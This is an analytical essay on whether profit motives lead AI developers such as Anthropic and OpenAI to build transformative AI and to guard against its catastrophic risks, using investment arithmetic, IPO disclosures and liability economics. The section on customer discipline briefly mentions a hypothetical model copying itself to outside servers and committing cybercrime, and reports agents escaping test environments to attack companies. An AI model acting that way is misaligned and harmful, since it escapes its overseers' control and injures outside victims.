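# Profit-driven firms and transformative AI: whether they will build it and whether they will recognise its catastrophic risks

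## The question and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it yet. Companies are spending the most on trying to build it. They raise money from investors who expect a return, and they earn revenue by selling access to their AI models. Some of the people who run these companies think the technology could kill a great many people, or everyone. So it matters whether the pursuit of profit pulls firms towards building such systems, and whether it also leads them to see the danger and act on it.

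This topic involves three separate questions. Will profit-seeking firms pursue transformative AI? Can they foresee when it will arrive? Will they recognise its catastrophic risks and act on them?

These three questions need separate answers, because a firm that stakes hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology has not necessarily thought hard about when it will work or what could go wrong. A company can spend heavily because the potential reward is large while having little idea of the year in which the work will pay off, as drug companies do with early research. It can also forecast progress well and misjudge the danger, since predicting sales and predicting how an unbuilt system might fail take different knowledge. Even a company that recognises a risk may not act on it. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude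 models, told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet the company continued to build it.

One of the answers does affect the other. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and a firm whose timeline is decades too long has little reason to prepare now, however well it understands the danger. Opinion on timelines is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, treats a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

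Few firms can try to build transformative AI. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Alibaba and other Chinese companies compete with them. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), three of the five released new flagship models within ten days in November: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the last of Google's Gemini 4 line. Google and Meta can draw on large advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from AI alone. Parekh's newsletter comparison of the two, *AI* (2026), puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and values each company at around $1.2 trillion. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. OpenAI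 filed confidentially for a listing in June, but by the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that it would not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from a research funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of these ways:

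- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The economic side of this matters most for questions about profit, since firms earn from changes in what people produce and buy. In a separate note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Coefficient Giving stressed how extreme a change it had in mind, because other people use "transformative technologies" for much smaller ones. Current revenue gives a rough sense of how far AI is from such a change. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $150 billion a year, less than 0.2% of a world economy that produces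 more than $100 trillion. Revenue understates the effect of AI, because customers pay less than the work is worth to them, but ten times that share would still fall far short of half the world's wages.

Many authors write instead about "AGI", artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky used Wikipedia's definition of AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction. A system could be one without being the other. An AI that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technology enough to count as transformative while failing at many ordinary human tasks. An AGI that cost more to run than the workers it replaced might change little,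 at least at first. Karnofsky expected that AGI would very probably be transformative, and he meant transformative AI to be the looser term.

Authors often use "AGI" and "transformative AI" interchangeably. In their paper on what interest rates imply for AI timelines, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use "AGI" in the title and "transformative AI" in the text, and explain that they mean a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others mean a system that passes a set of tests. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the technology can therefore give dates many years apart, because one is predicting when a capability will arrive and the other when it will affect the economy.

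### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk in which humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild.

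The two routes to catastrophe discussed most often are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to cause harm, for example to help them make a biological weapon. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. Bengio and colleagues class misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

The distinction between catastrophe and extinction matters for both economics and law. Someone who fears a disaster they might survive has a reason to save more as a precaution, while someone who expects humanity to die next year has no reason to save. Chow and colleagues point out that the two fears should therefore push interest rates in opposite directions, and that almost all existing research concerns survivable disasters. Survivors of a catastrophe can also sue the firm that caused it, prosecute its managers and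 write new rules, but after extinction nobody is left to do so. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a firm a reason to avoid a survivable catastrophe but not extinction.

### Expected value, externality and discounting

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each is. For results x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … Suppose a shop offers a £60 warranty on a washing machine that has a 10% chance of needing a £300 repair. The expected repair bill is 0.1 × £300 = £30, so the warranty costs twice what it saves on average. A household that could not afford a sudden £300 bill may sensibly buy it anyway.

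Investors who spread their money over many companies need less of that caution, because gains in some companies make up for losses in others, and they come closer to judging each bet by its expected value alone. But spreading money does not protect them against a loss that hits everything at once, as a global catastrophe would.

The same arithmetic gives weight to unlikely outcomes. In a world of more than eight billion people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means over eight million expected deaths. Whether such a figure affects a decision depends on whose gains and losses the decision-maker counts.

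An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on people outside the firm and is missing from its accounts. Suppose a café makes an extra £200 by playing loud music until midnight. The music keeps twenty neighbours awake, each of whom would have paid £15 for a quiet night, so it does £300 of harm. The café and its neighbours are £100 worse off overall, but the café's accounts show only the £200 gain. Even an owner who keeps careful accounts and forecasts sales well has no financial reason to turn the music down. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a developer's model helps to cure a disease and the developer collects only part of what the cure is worth to patients. Economists treat externalities as a form of market failure, whether or not anybody behaved badly.

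Discounting means valuing a future sum less than the same sum today. If savings earn 5% a year, £100 due in thirty years is worth about £23 now, because £23 saved today would grow to about £100 by then (100 ÷ 1.05³⁰ ≈ 23). People may also discount because they prefer to have things sooner or because they may not live to collect, and Chow and colleagues count both as time discounting. For a saver who also faced a 2% chance of dying each year, that £100 would be worth about £13. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Chow and colleagues report that when a new AIDS therapy lengthened life expectancy in Malawi, people responded by saving more and spending more on education.

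Companies usually discount future money more steeply than a household with a savings account, because their investors want higher returns than a bank pays. If a firm discounts at 12% a year, a certain loss of $100 million thirty years away counts as about $3 million in a decision today, while the same loss three years away counts as about $71 million. Even a loss that the firm itself would bear can therefore look small or large depending on when the firm expects it. This is one reason the question about foresight cannot be fully separated from the question about risk.

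### Whose profit

A profit-driven company need not be profitable. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors still paid $83 a share in November, presumably because they expect much larger profits later. Much of the profit motive therefore works through the share price, and the people connected to a company have quite different stakes in it. Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to publish its ownership before listing, although its arrangements are unusual.

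Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The founders still have an interest in a high share price, since it determines the value of both what they keep and what they give away. But the special share lets them accept a lower price if they choose to, because outside shareholders cannot outvote them.

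Managers answer to a board, and at Anthropic the top managers are also founders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, received nearly $18 million in 2025, largely in shares and options, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Its holder gains when the share price rises above the fixed price but loses nothing further when it falls below, so options can make a risky plan more attractive to a manager than to an ordinary shareholder.

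Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The law gives them wide discretion in how they balance the two. The purpose in Anthropic's charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and its share carries no claim on profits.

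Employees have less control, and many have more of their wealth in a single company. The Tech Portal reports that non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe may therefore have a large personal stake in how investors view the company during those months.

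Outside shareholders can lose no more than they paid, while their gains are unlimited. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, mostly without voting rights, and both also sell it computing power and compete with its models. Under one agreement, Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. As a supplier, Amazon earns money from Anthropic's growth whatever happens to the value of its stake.

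Unlike shareholders, lenders receive fixed payments, so they gain little from a breakthrough but lose if the borrower fails. Holders of Anthropic's convertible notes can exchange their loans for shares, so they do benefit from growth. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, equal to roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's income varies with use while many of its costs are fixed, and that Anthropic has warned slower growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. A long pause in new models, for safety or any other reason, would leave most of those costs in place. Lenders may therefore prefer caution in general but object to caution that stops revenue from growing.

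## Why expected profit draws firms to build transformative AI

### The investment calculation

A company deciding whether to fund transformative AI has to estimate what the attempt would cost, how likely it is to succeed, how much success would be worth to the world, what share of that worth the company could keep, and how long it would wait for the money. If C is the cost, p the probability of success, V the total value, s the share, T the wait in years and r the yearly discount rate, the expected profit in today's money is:

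p × s × V ÷ (1 + r)ᵀ − C

Suppose a company can spend $100 billion for a 5% chance of a prize worth $4 trillion, counting only the share it would keep and discounting for the wait. The expected value is 0.05 × $4 trillion = $200 billion, so the company gains $100 billion on average, although it has a 95% chance of losing its whole outlay. The bet breaks even at a 2.5% chance of success, so a board can sensibly approve the project while believing it will almost certainly fail.

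A prize of that size would be extraordinary. Investors who want a 10% return would pay about $4 trillion for a perpetual profit of $400 billion a year. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX together made about $142 billion of net profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, a rate of about $570 billion a year. The winner would have to earn about 70% as much as those seven companies combined.

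The answer is also sensitive to each estimate. Every row below the first changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Prize in today's money | Expected value | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4 trillion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Rivals copy the result and the company keeps a quarter of the prize | $1 trillion | $50 billion | −$50 billion |
| The state takes 60% of the prize | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion | −$20 billion |
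| The prize arrives ten years later, discounted at 12% a year | $1.3 trillion | $64 billion | −$36 billion |

A government could take a share of the profit through a windfall tax, a price cap or a takeover of the company. A tax on the profit sharply reduces the expected return on a project with a one-in-twenty chance of success, because the company pays the tax if it succeeds but gets no refund if it fails.

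Real projects have two advantages over the example. First, a company can stop early. Suppose it spends $20 billion and then has a 60% chance of learning that its approach is hopeless. It spends the other $80 billion only 40% of the time, so its expected cost is $20 billion + 0.4 × $80 billion = $52 billion. At that lower cost, even the prize that arrives ten years late is worth pursuing. Second, AI models earn money long before they are transformative, and that revenue can pay for part of the attempt.

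### How much of the gain a firm can keep

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion, nearly 40% of the value of the US stock market. SpaceX has claimed that its own market is worth $28.5 trillion. These figures are estimates of a "total addressable market", the sales a company would make if it won every possible customer. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Fortune that since Claude can do some work from end to end, its market is essentially the labour market for that work. This method is flawed because it values the work at today's wages. If an AI model does for $5 what a worker did for $100, the customer saves $95 and the developer's sales are $5.

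The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in US businesses outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations over the postwar period, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Innovators start with about 7% of the gain, and their share shrinks as their advantage wears off. Customers get nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus's revised 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, again found that innovators' profits were a tiny fraction of what their advances were worth to society.

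Nordhaus also showed what investors must assume to justify very high stock prices. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy" of the 1990s had jumped from 5% to 15% a year and that entrepreneurs kept 90% of the gain. This would have justified a $6 trillion rise in the value of their companies, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If the justified rise is proportional to the fraction of the gain that entrepreneurs keep, keeping 2.2% would have justified a rise of only about $150 billion.

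Applied to AI, his estimate weakens the case for investing but doesn't eliminate it. World output is about $118 trillion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Suppose AI raised it permanently by 10%. Discounted at 5%, that gain is worth about $236 trillion today, and 2.2% of it is $5.2 trillion. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers would all have a claim on that money. A developer that got a fifth of it would receive about $1 trillion, and a 5% chance of that would be worth $52 billion, too little to justify spending $100 billion. But if AI doubled world output, as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution eventually would, the gain would be ten times larger and the same chance would be worth over $500 billion, enough to justify the spending.

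Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy. A single firm may do much better, and there is some evidence that the leading AI developers are doing so. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on large language models through direct software connections, and that it and OpenAI together receive 86%. By the calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, or 66 cents after marketing and the fees it pays partners. Anthropic also hopes to use its models to build better ones, which could lengthen a lead. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files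 Its S-1*, reads this as the company's core business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

Other evidence fits Nordhaus better. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic cut the cost of a task by about 40% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic said it had preserved its margins. Customers received much of the benefit of the better technology within months. Brunicki also warned that Anthropic could lose its hold on the market as more companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow many firms to compete on price. Suppose a frontier model would earn its developer $10 billion a year above its running costs, or $30 billion over three years. If an open-weight model of similar quality appears after six months and removes four-fifths of that margin, the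 developer earns only $10 billion over the same period.

### Whether profit favours narrow AI

Instead of transformative AI, a firm interested only in profit could build something smaller that pays sooner. Suppose a tool for checking insurance claims costs $1 billion to develop and has a 60% chance of earning $5 billion after two years. Discounted at 12% a year, its expected value is about $2.4 billion, or $2.40 for every dollar spent. The $100 billion project returned $2 per dollar on average and usually nothing. Investors should fund the tool, and every similar tool they can find, before the larger project.

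But narrow products are limited in number and size, so a company with hundreds of billions to invest will run out of them. A general model can also be the cheapest way to make many narrow products at once. Much of Claude's revenue comes from writing software and doing office work, and the same model does both. A developer in that position can improve everything it sells by making the model more capable in general.

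Anthropic's spending would make sense both for a firm that hoped to build transformative AI and for one that cared only about its market share. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that only $2.38 billion of that went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. A company that wanted the highest profit this year would cut the research and sell the model it already had. Yet Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. On that account, Anthropic needs much of the research to keep its customers next year.

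The founders' motives are another reason to doubt that profit explains everything. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had the scientific aim of understanding intelligence and building it. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic's founders said they left OpenAI to create a company that put safety first, and they believed that safety research required building advanced models. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei said he barely noticed the dot-com boom as a teenager in San Francisco because he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth".

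These people started work on general AI when its commercial prospects were poor, and someone seeking only profit might well have stayed out of the field. But their motives cannot explain the current scale of the work. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing, and thezvi notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, mostly from investors who expected a return. Profit probably explains the size and speed of the effort much better than its origin.

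### What firms spent and earned in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the equipment inside them), according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

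That is far more than the outlay in the example, but only some of it is a bet on transformative AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company's cloud business, which sells computing to businesses, could reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's and Google's results presentations. Goldman Sachs estimated US investment in AI at 1.8% of the country's output in 2026, rising to 2.8% in 2028, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2% and 5%. Railways and the internet drew comparable investment although nobody expected machines to replace scientists, so the total alone does not show that the companies expect a larger prize.

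Some executives seem to have committed money to AI before working out exactly how they will earn it back. In April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Lee Sustar, an analyst at Forrester Research, attributed such bets to the apparent size of the payoff from leading in AI. Firms also invest because they fear coming second.

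Anthropic is more explicit about its goal. Its prospectus describes "Powerful AI" that can outperform top human experts in nearly all intellectual fields and work for weeks with little human help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Such a system would come close to passing Karnofsky's first test for transformative AI, which is whether it can do all the work of human scientists.

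Revenue has grown fast enough that firms could plausibly pay for research out of sales. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI has reached a similar size, according to Parekh's figures. Observer reported that Anthropic spent about $2.50 on computing for every dollar it earned in early 2025. That fell to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

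Some of this money, however, returns to the companies that invested it. The chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply Anthropic with computing expected to cost more than $20 billion. Amazon and Google also both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing, so part of their reported cloud growth comes from a customer they helped to fund. Anthropic's own sales are better evidence of demand, although the Los Angeles Times reported that two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of them in 2025.

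### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are the clearest case of a developer betting on its own growth. Reported totals range from $518 billion to $901 billion, mainly because the reports cover different dates and count different things.

The lower figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to the Reuters story, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The total consisted of $161.2 billion of equipment leases related to the chipmaker Broadcom, $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, up to $84.5 billion with xAI, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and over $20 billion with AMD. About 80% of the total is in commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay for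 even if it doesn't use the computing. It can end most of the xAI agreement with 90 days' notice.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reported that an October draft raised the total to more than $600 billion. The draft included $86 billion for renting Nvidia chips through smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda, which is almost exactly the amount of the increase. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reported that Anthropic left the total blank when it published the prospectus on 26 October. Amendments put the total at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

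These later totals cover all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, and they run to 2045. About $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Walter, Kurschat and Stephan (2026), in *Anthropic-IPO*, and the other half falls due over the following fifteen years. Anthropic had also signed more contracts. By November it had committed $121.3 billion to Google, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and $120.5 billion to SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Muppidi and Huang, in *Future in motion*. The increases in these three commitments come to about $60 billion. If the later total counts them in full, these increases and the contracts with smaller cloud companies account for about $146 billion of the $377 billion gap between the September and 2 November totals. The wider definition and the longer period presumably account for most of the rest.

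thezvi notes that Anthropic's riskier debt trades at a yield of about 8.5%. Discounted at that rate, and assuming fairly even payments within each period, the $901 billion total is worth roughly $550 billion now. Only part of that is a bet on future research, since the same chips will also serve paying customers.

Anthropic bought so much compute partly because buying too little had hurt it. Muppidi and Huang report that in late 2025 it ran short, limited free use of its products and raised some prices. Amodei said at the time that the "cone of uncertainty" around how much compute Anthropic would need was so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts, and it gave this as the main reason for its operating loss.

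Buying too much compute could cost more than buying too little. Anthropic's compute payments due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue ran at $68 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, it would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its current rate. That increase is much smaller than the past year's roughly twelvefold growth in sales, but Anthropic has to pay most of the bill even if growth stops.

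### The limits that shareholders and lenders set

The large technology companies used to pay for their data centres easily out of their own earnings, but they now have much less to spare. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital expenditure) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier.

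Shareholders have put pressure on managers over AI spending but have not yet stopped it. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, wiping out $500 billion of value in its worst trading day ever. They fell even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. AI spending was only part of the cause, since investors also worried about slower growth in Google's search business. Amazon's shares dropped by about 7% the same day after disappointing results. Microsoft's had risen by about 4% after it beat forecasts and reported less capital expenditure than analysts expected. Neither Alphabet nor Amazon cut its plans for 2026, and both said they would spend more in 2027.

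Companies have turned to lenders as their spare cash has shrunk. LaC News24 reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America expects that in 2027 the largest data-centre companies will spend about $163 billion more than they take in, so they would have to borrow much more or use up their savings.

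Lenders would never fund the original example, because they receive no share of the $4 trillion. On a one-year loan with a 5% chance of repayment, a lender would need to get back about twenty times the sum lent to break even. Frontier developers can borrow only because they have other income or because someone else agrees to cover part of the loss. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and its lenders have asked for considerable protection.

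UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes one example, a $63 billion deal from October. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are lending to a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Separately, Anthropic can pay some of its lease bills by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions.

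All these arrangements depend on customers continuing to buy, and the evidence on whether they will is mixed. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat. Businesses can pay for a promising tool for a while without a measurable return, but eventually their managers will want one. However, that share doesn't reflect how much each firm gains, and Anthropic's growth has come largely from existing customers using far more Claude. Observer reported that business customers as a group spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as they had a year earlier. Heavy use by a limited number of firms could support revenue for some time, but 79% of Anthropic's sales vary with use, so they could also fall quickly.

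## Harm that a firm does not pay for: liability, insurance and customers

### The judgment-proof problem

Courts can make a company pay for harm it does to outsiders, which gives it a financial reason to be careful, but they cannot collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes behaviour. In its simplest example, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. A $100,000 judgment is no worse for that person than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

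AI developers can face the same problem on a far larger scale. Suppose an AI system could cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. A precaution that costs $10 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. This would save society an average of 0.5% × $5 trillion = $25 billion a year, which is more than the precaution costs. But the developer can lose only $1 trillion, so its own average saving would be 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year, and it declines to take the precaution. The developer makes the wrong choice for society even though it knows both the probability and the size of the harm. It would have to be worth $2 trillion to break even on the precaution.

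Shavell models the general case. A firm with assets y spends x on care, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. If y is less than h, a firm that judges bets by their expected value alone minimises x + p(x)y instead, because it can lose only its assets. Society should add care until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm, but a firm whose assets are a fifth of the harm stops when its last dollar still prevents five.

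Bankruptcy limits how much a developer can pay for a disaster, and this can increase the risk by a larger factor than it reduces safety spending. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) uses an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which an attacker uses a developer's model to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. The victims sue the developer, which is worth only $800 billion. Baker assumes that losing $400 billion would bankrupt it, since much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million, but the developer would expect to pay only $40 million. In Baker's model, each extra $20 million or so of safety spending cuts the risk to a tenth. The developer would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. Spending that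 amount, which is less than three times as much, would leave less than a twelfth of the risk.

Baker's adjustment matters for real developers too. If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, the suppliers and lenders to which it has committed roughly $900 billion would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

Liability should also stop firms from running systems that are not worth the risk. Suppose the system brings its developer $20 billion a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the precaution, which costs $10 billion, the expected harm is $25 billion, so nobody should run it. But the developer skips the precaution and runs the system at a profit, because it expects to pay only $10 billion a year in damages. Real AI models also bring large benefits to customers. These could justify running the models but not skipping the precaution, because customers would get the benefits either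 way.

All this assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees it from liability altogether. If courts treat the $10 billion precaution as proper care, a developer worth $1 trillion that skips it expects to pay 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion in damages. One that takes it pays the same $10 billion for the precaution and no damages. A developer worth slightly more than $1 trillion would therefore take the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would have to be worth over $2 trillion.

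Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for the 0.5% risk that remains, so it may still run a system that does more harm than good. Courts would also have to decide what proper care means for a technology that changes every few months. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as it does here, and not just effort. But negligence still gives the stronger incentive when there is a single fixed precaution, as in this example.

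There is evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong signs of this judgment-proof effect in studies of environmental damage. He also notes that safety is slightly cheaper for a firm because it would lose some of the money it spends on safety anyway if an accident happened. This discount shrinks as the accident becomes less likely. In the $5 trillion example it is worth 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million, far too little to change the decision.

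### Harm that customers punish

Companies can lose money by harming their customers even if nobody sues. Trout separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt other people. For example, an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a customer's main computer system hurts a buyer. A model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes hurts people who may never have bought anything from its developer.

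Customers can punish a developer quickly by leaving. If a serious fault or data breach drove away customers who provided a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $6.8 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Preventing the fault or breach would therefore be worth billions to Anthropic even if no court held it liable.

This discipline depends on what customers can see. Trout reports that the less buyers know about a product's safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the best level. Concern for reputation can partly make up for buyers' ignorance, but less so as competition increases. Customers can easily notice that a model writes faulty code, but they can hardly tell whether it would behave differently in a rare, untested situation.

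Customers also have little financial reason to punish a developer for harming strangers. A bank that uses a model to check contracts loses nothing directly if the same model helps somebody else make a weapon, because the model still checks contracts as well as before. The bank might leave in disgust, or because it expects regulators to shut the model down. Some AI agents have already escaped test environments and attacked companies, as the finance academic Marta Khomyn notes in a CNA commentary, *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). The victim of such an attack may not be a customer who can stop buying from the developer, but it can still sue, and the developer can pay if the damage is moderate. If the damage exceeds the developer's assets, neither lost sales nor lawsuits give the developer enough reason to be careful.

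Khomyn argues that companies will lose money on safety investments unless governments set safety standards. This is too strong for faults that customers notice, since fixing them can bring in revenue. It is much more plausible for precautions against catastrophe, because a developer pays their full cost and receives a fraction of the benefit.

Some safety work also benefits customers. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell and probably less likely to act against its developer's wishes. Trout similarly argues that if survivable catastrophes and extinction have related causes, measures against the former should also reduce the chance of the latter. But customers will pay for safety work only until the product serves them well, and won't pay for the extra testing that would reveal a one-in-a-thousand failure affecting mainly other people.

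### Safety investment in the AI supply chain

Many people use AI through a company that has built a product on another company's model. A travel agency, for example, might rent a developer's model for its customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks whether the agency and the developer would each spend enough to prevent such mistakes. He deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more safety training can reduce.

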